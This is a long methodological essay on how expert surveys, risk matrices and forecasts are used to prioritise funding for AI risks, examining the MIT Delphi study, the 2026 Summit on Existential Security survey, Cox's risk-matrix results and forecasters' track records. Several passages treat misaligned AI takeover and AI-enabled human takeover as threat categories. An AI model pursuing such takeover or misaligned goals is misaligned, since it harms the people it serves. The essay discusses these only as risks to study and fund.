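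An equally odd comparison is that a privacy breach affecting slightly more than a million people counts as severe, the same level as hundreds of thousands of deaths. Saeri and colleagues admitted that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggested that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They kept a single scale so they could compare 24 very different risks, and any such scale requires judgements like these.

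According to MIT FutureTech, experts who thought a risk could cause several kinds of harm were told to use the highest severity level among them. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic by meeting only the financial threshold, even if it was unlikely to kill anyone.

The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. The researchers raised it to $100 billion because people who tested the survey thought it was too low, and because some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. They left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion, for example, doesn't fall into any level.

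The question asked about harm "over the next 5 years" but didn't explain whether to add up losses that arrive gradually, which could easily affect an answer. One expert, commenting on discrimination, thought that even with pragmatic mitigations, people would struggle to keep the cost of biased AI below $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, which counts as a catastrophe under the study's definition. But an expert who applied the threshold to a single year would find that $20 billion falls in the gap between severity levels.

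A funder therefore can't treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe as a 10 percent chance of a million deaths, let alone of human extinction. Saeri and colleagues noted that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030.

The definition also affects the project's main policy argument. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established frameworks for managing risk would call a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". The frameworks Saeri and colleagues cited come from two American agencies responsible for dams. The comparison is persuasive for a disaster that kills a million people, even if the experts' probabilities are ten times too high. It is much less persuasive for $100 billion of fraud spread over five years and many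 countries.

### Adding up the risks

Suppose that 18 risks each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and that none affects any other. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

That would mean an 85 percent chance by 2030. Pragmatic mitigations would lower it only to about 80 percent by the same calculation, with three risks at 12 percent, two at 11 percent and the other 19 at only 5 percent. Few people who study AI risk would accept either figure for disasters that kill millions, though some might for disasters defined by financial losses.

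The calculation is wrong because the risks are not independent. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against combining the probabilities into one figure because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

The risk definitions overlap, so an expert could reasonably put the same future event in several rows. The definition of dangerous capabilities includes harm caused by malicious people and by misaligned systems, so a misaligned AI that attacked a power grid could count in the rows for dangerous capabilities, misalignment and cyberattacks. The definition of concentration of power includes growing inequality, which has its own row.

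Some risks also cause others. Slattery, a co-author of the study, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that competition is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks." A company racing its competitors may release a model that helps people build weapons, and the resulting deaths would belong in both the competition and weapons rows. Failures of government oversight could also make almost every other risk on the list more likely.

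Finally, the risks share causes. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI advances very fast and people manage it badly. If that happens, each of the 18 risks has a 46 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Otherwise, each has a 1 percent chance. Every risk still has a 10 percent chance overall (0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.01), but the chance of at least one catastrophe drops from 85 percent to about 33 percent, because the catastrophes mostly happen together. These numbers are invented, but the pattern seems realistic.

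The published probabilities are therefore consistent with any chance of at least one catastrophe from about 22 percent, the chance of the most likely one, up to 100 percent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for this total. No single expert is committed to any of these figures either, because the experts rated only about eight risks each on average.

### How much of the risk comes from AI

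When Slattery (2026) announced the study on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the commenter Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If they barely changed, AI might not have increased the dangers, and people might associate it with every danger only because it is becoming part of almost everything.

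This is a good objection, and the study can't resolve it because its questions didn't include a comparison without AI. Criminals were causing enormous losses before they had capable AI models. If they now use AI for most of their work, an expert could count nearly all cybercrime as harm from AI, including crimes that would have happened anyway.

Suppose an expert puts the chance that cyberattacks cause a catastrophe at 20 percent with AI and 15 percent without it. AI adds only five percentage points. The full 20 percent may still interest someone who funds computer security, but a funder deciding how much to spend on AI safety needs to know the five-point increase. Grilo's point applies less to misalignment, a risk that could hardly exist without advanced AI.

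Saeri and colleagues also cautioned that their experts were specialists in AI risk, had no record of accurate forecasting, and may have been especially worried about their own fields. They added that the scale measured harm to people and institutions, so it probably undercounted harm to animals and didn't suit the question of whether AI systems could suffer. They asked readers not to treat the low score for AI welfare as a judgement that it is unimportant.

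They also warned that some rows are very broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a government building autonomous weapons and a lone criminal using an ordinary AI tool. A funder might support arms control talks to address the first and better customer screening to address the second, but the 21 percent figure doesn't help in choosing between them.

### A matrix with one column

As a risk-by-stage matrix, the study would have 24 rows, one for each risk, and a single column for 2025 to 2030. Its two scenarios don't add a stage, because they differ in how people respond to AI rather than in what AI can do. The AI Risk Repository has timing codes for the same risks, but they can't supply the missing columns because they count what earlier writers listed.

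Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year period because a shorter one might have tied experts too closely to current systems, and a longer one would have added a lot of uncertainty. They wanted to leave enough time for a sudden jump in capability. The five-year period was sensible for a general ranking, but it left experts free to imagine different kinds of AI.

Their comments on misalignment suggest that this happened. One expert expected the leading models of 2030 to complete 40- to 80-hour engineering tasks on their own, which could allow sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Another doubted that AI could yet form its own goals and didn't expect companies to release a system that could.

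A single estimate for the whole period also doesn't show when the danger would arrive. A 21 percent chance of catastrophe over five years could mean about 11 percent in each half, or 2 percent in the first half and 19 percent in the second. A funder would want measures that work immediately in the first case, but would have time for two years of research in the second. Dangers that arrive after September 2030 don't count, so an expert who expects superintelligence in 2032 should give its risks a low score here, however severe they would be.

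### What the mitigation scenario can say about further work

The drop between the two scenarios seems to measure how much safety work would help. It is ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and nine for weapons and cyberattacks. At the very least, experts thought practical measures could prevent a good deal of harm within five years.

But Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the measures short and general because they feared that details such as a spending figure would influence the answers without meaning much to the experts. They acknowledged that the experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One might have pictured companies testing their models more carefully, and another might have pictured strict laws in every major country. Because the measures have no stated cost, a funder can't work out the price of each point in the ten-point drop.

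The drop also measures the effect of everything that companies and governments might do, while a grant only adds to what they would do anyway. Business as usual assumes no additional measures, which is unlikely over five years. For example, if new laws and company policies would lower the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 22 to 14 percent without any grants, funders could gain only two of the ten points through pragmatic measures.

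Larger drops don't necessarily mean that a risk is easier to reduce. Saeri and colleagues noted that high probabilities have more room to fall, and that their design couldn't separate this effect from tractability. Comparing proportional drops helps a little to separate the two. The chance of catastrophe falls by a little under half for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for misalignment, and by about 39 percent for concentration of power. It falls by nearly 60 percent for competition between developers, which starts from a lower probability than weapons and cyberattacks, so room to fall can't be the whole explanation.

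Competition is not necessarily the easiest of these problems to fix. The danger of a race is that companies and governments skip precautions to avoid falling behind, and the mitigation scenario removes much of that danger by assuming that they take sensible ones. A funder would first have to persuade them to do so, and the experts did not estimate the chance of success.

The five risks that stay above 10 percent are hard to interpret for a similar reason. They may need much more money, or more money may achieve little. One expert argued that technical measures alone could hardly reverse the concentration of power, because the companies that develop AI are also well placed to profit from it. That is a reason to consider other measures, such as competition law or public ownership, rather than to give up on the problem.

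To estimate the value of further work, researchers could describe to experts the measures that seem likely to happen anyway and ask them for the chance of catastrophe. They could then add one specific programme, such as $100 million for securing AI models against theft, and ask the same experts for a new estimate. The difference would often be a fraction of a percentage point, which people find hard to judge, but it would at least estimate how much the programme reduces the risk, which is what a funder needs to know.

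## Experts saying where resources should move: the 2026 Summit on Existential Security survey

Asking people in the field where they would move resources is quicker than estimating how much a programme would reduce a risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk. The organisers asked attendees this question in February 2026. They published the results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers.

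The respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Their median date for a 50 percent chance of AGI was 2033.

### The answers

Respondents answered the question about resources "on the current margin" for each of several areas, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

| Area | Mean score |
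|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover | +0.78 |
| Better futures | +0.51 |
| Misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 |

In an AI-enabled human takeover, a person or small group uses AI to seize power, perhaps to set up a permanent authoritarian state. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a single person could, in the extreme case, have the help of millions of superintelligent systems. In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems seize power for themselves. Better futures work is meant to improve how well things go if humanity survives.

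Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more work on human takeover. The mean response was +0.78, which gives a total of 46 points, and at least 43 of those points came from the 43 supporters. Many supporters could therefore have answered "much more" only if a fair number of other respondents wanted less.

The organisers thought the negative score for misaligned AI was perhaps the most surprising result for this audience. The score is only very slightly negative. If everyone answered, the scores add up to −8, so the mean would have been zero if eight people had each answered one step higher.

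The survey's categories may also have affected this result. One respondent wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI, and would have given it "much more". Any respondent who thought a pause was the best protection against misaligned AI had no obvious category for that view.

In another question, people could choose up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by about 15 percent of the 58 people who answered. If everyone had picked three at random, it would have got 21 percent. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States.

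This result doesn't show that respondents wanted to cut technical research, because someone who would have ranked it fourth looks the same in the results as someone who would halve its budget. It also doesn't show that they had given up on reducing the risk of misalignment, since policy and corporate advocacy could do that by making companies more careful. One respondent chose sub-fields that would help society respond well to a serious but survivable crisis, which is work to do now for a benefit at a later stage.

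The word "resources" is also vague. Attendees who wrote memos for the Summit broadly agreed that AI safety is short of talented people rather than money. A vote for more resources could therefore mean more staff, since grantees given extra money might find few people to hire.

### The split by expected date

The published mean score for misaligned AI, −0.14, averages opposing views. Respondents who thought AGI had at least an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more resources for this risk, and those who put that point later leaned substantially towards fewer. To illustrate with invented group figures, 24 people averaging +0.25 and 35 averaging −0.4 would produce that mean. A funder who saw only the mean might think attendees were content with current spending, when both groups wanted to change it.

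It isn't clear why the date matters so much. People who expected AGI earlier also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means dates explain about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates. Disagreement about the size of the risk therefore probably isn't the whole explanation. People who expect AGI soon may think the field has too little time to grow by itself. Those who expect it later may be counting on future researchers, helped by better AI, to do much of the work.

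The dividing line is also imprecise, because the survey's definition of AGI includes manual jobs. The middle half of the AGI dates fell between 2031 and 2036, so a definition that left out robotics could move quite a few respondents across the line.

A stage column might show what the two groups really disagree about. In this invented example, three people say whether the field should now spend more or less on misaligned AI, first if AGI is at most six years away and then if it is further off.

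| Respondent (invented) | Expected date of AGI | Score if AGI is near | Score if AGI is further off | Answer to the Summit's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| B | 2037 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 2037 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A and B agree completely about what to do in each case and differ only about the date, yet in the Summit survey B would seem to agree with C and disagree with A. If AI progressed faster than B expected, B would switch to A's answer and C wouldn't. A funder would want to know that in advance, particularly as the real answers are from February 2026. If people in the later group now expect earlier dates, the mean for misaligned AI could already be positive.

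These columns measure how far away AGI is, because the question is about spending today. They don't show what the field should do once human-level AI or superintelligence exists, which experts would have to answer separately.

### Who answered, and what they had read

The organisers described the respondents as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by central members of the same circle, and then polled them. The commenter guessed that this circle represented about 30 percent of thinking on these subjects. The organisers replied that some selection was fair for an event about existential risk.

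A second commenter listed groups whose views the Summit might have missed:

- people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation
- campaigners for a pause in AI development
- academic researchers in machine learning
- people who study the social and political side of safety and the interaction of many AI systems
- people around Anthropic

An attendee thought that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The second commenter cared less about numbers than about whether the organisers had invited the sharpest critics of the consensus, and guessed that the Summit would do neither very well nor terribly at this. The commenter also doubted that everyone at such a large gathering was really a leader.

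Selection also affects the dates, because someone who thinks AGI is very far off is less likely to make a career in AI safety. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which questioned 2,778 published AI researchers, the middle half of respondents' median dates for full automation ran from around 2045 to beyond 2120, by one commenter's reading. That survey was older and used a different definition, but at least three-quarters of its respondents would clearly belong in the Summit's later group. If their funding views varied with their dates as Summit attendees' did, they would lean further against extra work on misaligned AI. This is only a guess, since they may well differ from attendees in other ways.

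The first commenter also suspected that the reading had influenced the highest score. The organisers' reading list included several widely read memos that argued for prioritising AI-enabled human takeover. The organisers agreed that the agenda and some of the most popular memos had emphasised this risk, and that some people had answered the survey after reading those memos. But the organisers had soon stopped choosing which memos to highlight and ordered them by attendees' votes instead. Memos about the risks from aligned AI did very well in the voting, while some of those the organisers had first highlighted did less well.

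The organisers added that disagreements about how the field was spending its resources had partly prompted the survey, so many attendees would already have thought about the question. They didn't have full data on when people answered, but believed many had probably done so before reading the memos and before the full agenda came out.

The votes are weak evidence against the commenter's suspicion, because people may have voted for memos that had just persuaded them. The timing is a better argument against it, and the organisers could test this by comparing early answers with late ones. Changing one's mind after reading a good argument is reasonable, but if the same few memos persuaded many of the 43 supporters, a funder who has read those memos shouldn't treat the votes as 43 independent pieces of evidence.

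The case for this work doesn't depend on the Summit. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world and calls for much more effort. But it advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly, because the field is young and badly executed plans could backfire. Someone who held this view could vote for "more" without wanting a funder to expand the field quickly.

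### A growing budget or a fixed one

The first commenter also said it was unclear whether "margin" meant a growing budget or a fixed one. The same beliefs can lead to different scores under these two readings.

Let X be the whole budget, xᵢ the amount that area i gets now and sᵢ the share of the budget a respondent thinks it should get. With a fixed budget, the respondent wants area i to change by

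sᵢX − xᵢ

The changes sum to zero across all the areas, because the shares add up to 1 and current spending adds up to X. If the budget grows by G, the respondent wants a change of

sᵢ(X + G) − xᵢ = (sᵢX − xᵢ) + sᵢG

Every area gains its share of the new money, so all the changes can be positive. Here is an invented respondent who thinks misaligned AI gets somewhat too much of a $100 million budget:

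| Area (invented figures, $ million) | Spending now | Preferred share | Change with a fixed budget | Change if the budget grows to 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover | 60 | 50% | −10 | +15 |
| AI-enabled human takeover | 20 | 30% | +10 | +25 |
| Better futures | 20 | 20% | 0 | +10 |
| Total | 100 | 100% | 0 | +50 |

If this person assumed a fixed budget, they would ask for less work on misaligned AI, more on human takeover and no change for better futures. If they assumed the larger budget, they would ask for more of all three. Their answer on misaligned AI switches from less to more once the budget grows by more than 20 percent. If half of a group assumed the fixed budget and half the larger one, the group could appear evenly split over misaligned AI even though its members agreed about everything.

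The survey scores don't have to sum to zero under a fixed budget, even though the dollar changes do. Moving $10 million from misaligned AI to human takeover cuts funding for the first by 17 percent and raises it for the second by 50 percent, so a respondent might reasonably answer "less" (−1) and "much more" (+2). The three published means add up to more than zero, but that doesn't show which reading was more common.

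Individual answers would better show whether respondents had a fixed budget in mind. Anyone who asked for more in at least one area and less in none can't have been dividing a fixed budget among the areas listed. But asking for less in an area wouldn't prove that a respondent assumed a fixed budget, because someone with a growing budget in mind might still want to shrink an area they thought badly overfunded.

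The results also deserve different weight under the two readings. The +0.78 for human takeover shows stronger support if most people had a fixed budget in mind, because more work there would take money from something else. A vote for less work on misaligned AI is a stronger judgment if the budget is growing, because it means shrinking the field when there is money to expand it. The ambiguity is less likely to explain the split by date, since everyone saw the same wording. It could do so only if people with early dates tended to read the question differently from people with late ones.

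Research on public spending suggests that a budget constraint can change survey answers a good deal. *Public opinion on policy and budgetary trade-offs in European welfare states* surveyed people in eight countries and found that social investments such as education were very popular, but that support dropped considerably once people faced realistic budget constraints. It dropped most when the money would come from cuts to social transfers, rather than from higher taxes or more public debt. Summit attendees probably know their field's finances better than most voters know their government's, so a constraint may change their answers less.

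*Measuring Attitudes towards Public Spending using a Multivariate Tax Summary Experiment* (2021) warns that simple questions can elicit unrealistic demands, but that a comprehensive budgeting task is likely to be extremely difficult for the average respondent. People who work on existential risk could probably manage a short version with a handful of areas. The organisers could ask them to divide $100 million of new money, and then ask what they would cut if the same sum had to come from existing work. The answers would be useful to funders whether their budgets are growing or fixed, and would give them amounts to debate as well as a direction.

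## Whether importance scores can be measured

In the invented matrix of three risks and three capability stages, misalignment and misuse have the same row total, 11. This tie depends on how far apart the points on the scale are and on where one stage ends and the next begins, so a funder can't infer from it that the two risks matter equally.

### Changing the scale and the columns

Adding up scores assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. Suppose each step instead means ten times as much harm, so the scores from 1 to 5 stand for 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The same expert answers would then total 11,010 for misalignment and 2,100 for misuse. Steps this large are realistic, since one step on the MIT Delphi study's harm scale can mean ten thousand times as many deaths.

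A different scale would favour misuse. Each row contains a 4, so the comparison depends on the remaining scores, which are 2 and 5 for misalignment and 3 and 4 for misuse. Misuse ranks higher whenever the step from 2 to 3 is bigger than the step from 4 to 5. That could happen if experts gave a 3 to any risk that needed serious attention and distinguished little between a 4 and a 5.

Splitting a column can also break the tie. Someone might split "today's systems" into chatbots and AI agents, and experts might give each half the score they had given the whole. Someone else might split "superintelligence" into an early and a late period.

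| Risk domain (invented scores) | Original total | Steps of ten | "Today's systems" split | "Superintelligence" split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (2, 4, 5) | 11 | 11,010 | 13 | 16 |
| Misuse (4, 4, 3) | 11 | 2,100 | 15 | 14 |
| Concentration of power (2, 4, 4) | 10 | 2,010 | 12 | 14 |

Using averages instead of totals doesn't help, because misuse would still lead by 3.75 to 3.25 after the first split. Splitting a column doubles the weight of that stage. Leaving every column whole also assigns weights, so whoever chooses the columns has already decided how much each stage counts.

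Misalignment scores at least as high as concentration of power in every column of the example, so its total can't be lower on any scale that keeps the order of the scores, however anyone divides the columns. No other comparison in the example is independent of these choices. Misuse scores higher than concentration of power today but lower under superintelligence, so their order depends on the weights. Before considering the totals in a real matrix, a funder can check whether one risk scores at least as high as another in every column.

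### Cox's results on ordinary risk matrices

The likelihood-severity matrix, which turns a frequency category and a severity category into a priority such as low, medium or high, has related faults. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analyzes these matrices mathematically and finds that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 percent. One cause is range compression, where very different risks get the same rating.

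These tables can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blogger's guide to the proofs, attributes this to the cells' straight edges. If risk is probability times impact, the lines joining equal risks are curved, so a higher-rated cell can contain some risks that are smaller than some in a lower-rated cell.

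Cox's two modest conditions for a matrix are that every risk rated red (the top priority) is greater than every risk rated green (the bottom one), and that a small increase in probability and impact doesn't move a risk straight from green to red. Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid meets both conditions. It makes the low-probability row and the low-impact column green, the high-probability, high-impact cell red, and the other three cells yellow.

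Even this colouring can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose both axes run from 0 to 1 and the grid divides them into equal thirds. A risk with a probability of 0.30 and an impact of 1.00 is green, with an expected harm of 0.30. A risk with a probability of 0.35 and an impact of 0.35 is yellow, though its expected harm is only about 0.12.

The worst case arises when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the more harmful events are also the rarer ones. Cox's example, as Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, retell it, uses a two-by-two grid. A risk that is low on both axes gets a low rating, one that is high on both gets a high rating, and the others get a medium rating. All the risks lie on the line

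frequency = z − severity

If z is 0.75 and each axis divides at 0.5, some of the risks look like this:

| Severity | Frequency | Rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

Every risk on the line rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low. Using the ratings to decide which of the two is larger would therefore always give the wrong answer, while tossing a coin would be right about half the time.

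Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). Range compression was clear, as infections rated low differed up to a thousandfold in estimated risk. But they found a reversal only after adding artificial infections that followed the trend in the data. Two of these, with estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, were rated medium, while TT virus, a real infection with an estimated risk of 10, was rated low.

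They concluded that organisations should keep using risk matrices to "inform, but not drive" decisions. None of the real infections was in the high or very high categories, so the test provides little evidence about the top of the matrix, which matters most for setting priorities.

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) were more favourable. They strongly recommended risk matrices to companies trying to build AGI, because a matrix lets a company compare risks and decide which to treat first. They also thought techniques borrowed from other industries would not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI, and advised companies to use several techniques together.

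### Which of these faults carry over

Range compression also affects risk-by-stage matrices. In the invented example, five of the nine cells contain a 4, and 11 of the 36 pairs of cells have equal scores. Cox's criticism of ambiguous inputs applies too, since he found that different users could give the same risks opposite ratings.

The worse-than-random result doesn't apply directly to risk-by-stage matrices, because it concerns tables that calculate a rating from a risk's position on two ordered axes. In these matrices, an expert can put any number in any cell. Cox's colouring rules don't apply either, so the score for misalignment could jump from 1 to 5 between neighbouring columns without contradiction.

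The problem returns if the organisers derive each score from a likelihood category and a severity category, or if experts do so in their heads. AI risks may well have the negative correlation between likelihood and severity that causes the problem. Scams and factual errors happen constantly but each does limited harm, while a takeover by AI would be unlikely in any given year but enormously harmful.

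Cox (2009) argues in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that funding projects from the top of any priority list until the money runs out can miss the set of projects that reduces risk most. This can happen when the projects' benefits are uncertain and correlated. For example, the two highest-scoring projects might both assume that researchers can detect a model's intentions from its internal activity. If they can't, both projects fail, so a cautious funder might replace one with a lower-scoring project that doesn't need the assumption.

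### Sampling error, disagreement and uncertainty about the world

Suppose 14 experts score each cell, which is how many people attended the AI security workshop, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If different people score the two cells and answer independently, the 95 percent margin on the difference between the two averages is

1.96 × √(1/14 + 1/14) ≈ 0.74

A gap between 4.2 and 3.6 could therefore easily be due to who happened to take part. Adding raters reduces this sampling error, but slowly. Halving the margin would take 56 raters for each cell. Having the same people rate both cells also usually helps, because someone who gives high scores to everything raises both averages. If their scores for the two cells had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would drop to about 0.52.

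Errors accumulate when a funder adds cells. If the scores in every cell are independent, the margin on the difference between two three-column totals is about 1.28, so the one-point lead of misalignment over concentration of power would be within that margin. Nine cells also form 36 pairs to compare. Even if experts in general thought all nine equally important, the scores in one or two pairs would probably differ by more than the 95 percent margin.

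Asking more experts doesn't reduce the disagreement among them. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent.

The ordinary average of those two figures is about 10 percent, which neither group believes. Their geometric average, the square root of their product, is about 1.5 percent. A funder could therefore use the same two opinions to get answers that differ by a factor of more than six. Recruiting a thousand more people from each group would make either average more precise but wouldn't bring the two groups any closer.

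Experts can also agree completely and still be very uncertain. If they all gave a 50 percent chance that current alignment methods will work on superintelligence, there would be no disagreement and no sampling error, but nobody would know whether the methods will work. A score from 1 to 5 doesn't show this uncertainty. One expert may give a 3 because they are confident the danger is moderate, and another because they think it could be anything from trivial to disastrous. The second expert should probably value research into the question more, since the findings could change their estimate a great deal.

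### Errors that experts share

The usual margin of error assumes that each expert's mistakes are independent. Experts who have read the same papers and talked to the same colleagues are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If each person's error has a variance of σ² and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error among n people is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

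Only the second part shrinks as n grows. With a correlation of 0.3, 14 experts are worth about three independent ones, and a million would be worth no more than 3.3. The spread of the scores doesn't reveal a shared error either, because such an error pushes everyone's answer in the same direction.

Errors that experts share distort comparisons between cells only when they affect some cells more than others. If experts overrate all the cells by the same amount, the differences between cells stay correct. But if they all expect AI to progress too slowly, they would underrate the dangers of advanced systems in any survey that ends in a fixed year.

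### What could validate a score

A score of 4 for "misuse at human-level AI" doesn't predict any specific event, so no event could prove it wrong. Researchers could ask the same experts again a few months later, or ask a second panel. Similar answers would show that the scores are repeatable, but both sets of answers could contain the same mistake.

A stronger test would replace the score with forecasts of defined events. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. In May and June 2026, the institute asked experts to forecast cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median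 expert predicted $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. These forecasts can be checked against the FBI's figures, though reported losses are only a small part of what "misuse" covers.

The same survey's scenarios are close to capability columns. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent in the slow scenario and 10 percent in the rapid one. These figures cover all AI catastrophes together, so they would fill only one row.

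Every capability column requires a conditional forecast of this type, a forecast of what will happen if something else happens first. Conditional forecasts are harder to check because they can be tested only if their condition is met. If progress is slow, nobody will learn whether the figure for rapid progress was right.

Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that even a correct conditional forecast needn't show what causes what. For example, catastrophe might be more likely in a world with rapid AI progress partly because rivalry between countries had caused both the progress and the danger. Slowing AI alone would then help less than the forecasts suggest. Alexander reports that the institute is studying causal forecasts with the strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with history.

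### How forecasters have done on AI

The remaining option is to look at how well the same kinds of people have predicted AI so far. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts on 172 questions from 169 people. Some were experts on particular threats, and others were superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting events. By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had known answers. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

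| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, especially the superforecasters. Language models improved faster than expected, which affected all four results, so they should not be counted as four separate failures. Asking more people of the same kind would not have removed this shared error.

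The forecasters were too optimistic about at least one technology, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. These machines removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. A funder therefore can't correct expert forecasts by assuming that technology always arrives sooner than people think.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The medians of everyone's forecasts were more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, but they didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

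Participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. This is the most awkward result for anyone scoring catastrophes, because it means the tournament gives a funder no reason to prefer the estimates of either the most worried or the least worried participants.

Forecasters who paid close attention to AI were more accurate on some questions than on others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analysed the answers of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. They were less accurate on a test of hacking skill, where they expected 62 percent and the result was 82 percent.

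Their forecasts of effects outside the laboratory were less accurate. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They put the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high at 30 percent, and OpenAI did raise it. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. An importance score depends on effects like these at least as much as on test results.

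Forecasts have continued to lag behind AI in 2026. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, experts predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Their median prediction was 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

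AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Alexander notes that earlier that summer, top forecasters had put the chance of this happening within the year at 5 percent.

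Todd's scorecard also shows that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. People have therefore underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would advance, but not always how quickly AI would affect the world.

### The forecasts on AI and epidemics

Research on biological risk shows how hard it is to turn a prediction about AI's abilities into one about harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of solving problems with laboratory experiments.

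Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5 percent. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cited the fivefold increase in its case for more funding.

A later survey makes that increase look doubtful. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely a very similar outbreak was in 2028. AI had passed the test by then, yet the median answer was again 0.3 percent. This isn't a clean comparison, because the panels were different and the second definition also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. But if passing the test raised experts' estimates fivefold, the second median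 should have been at least somewhat higher.

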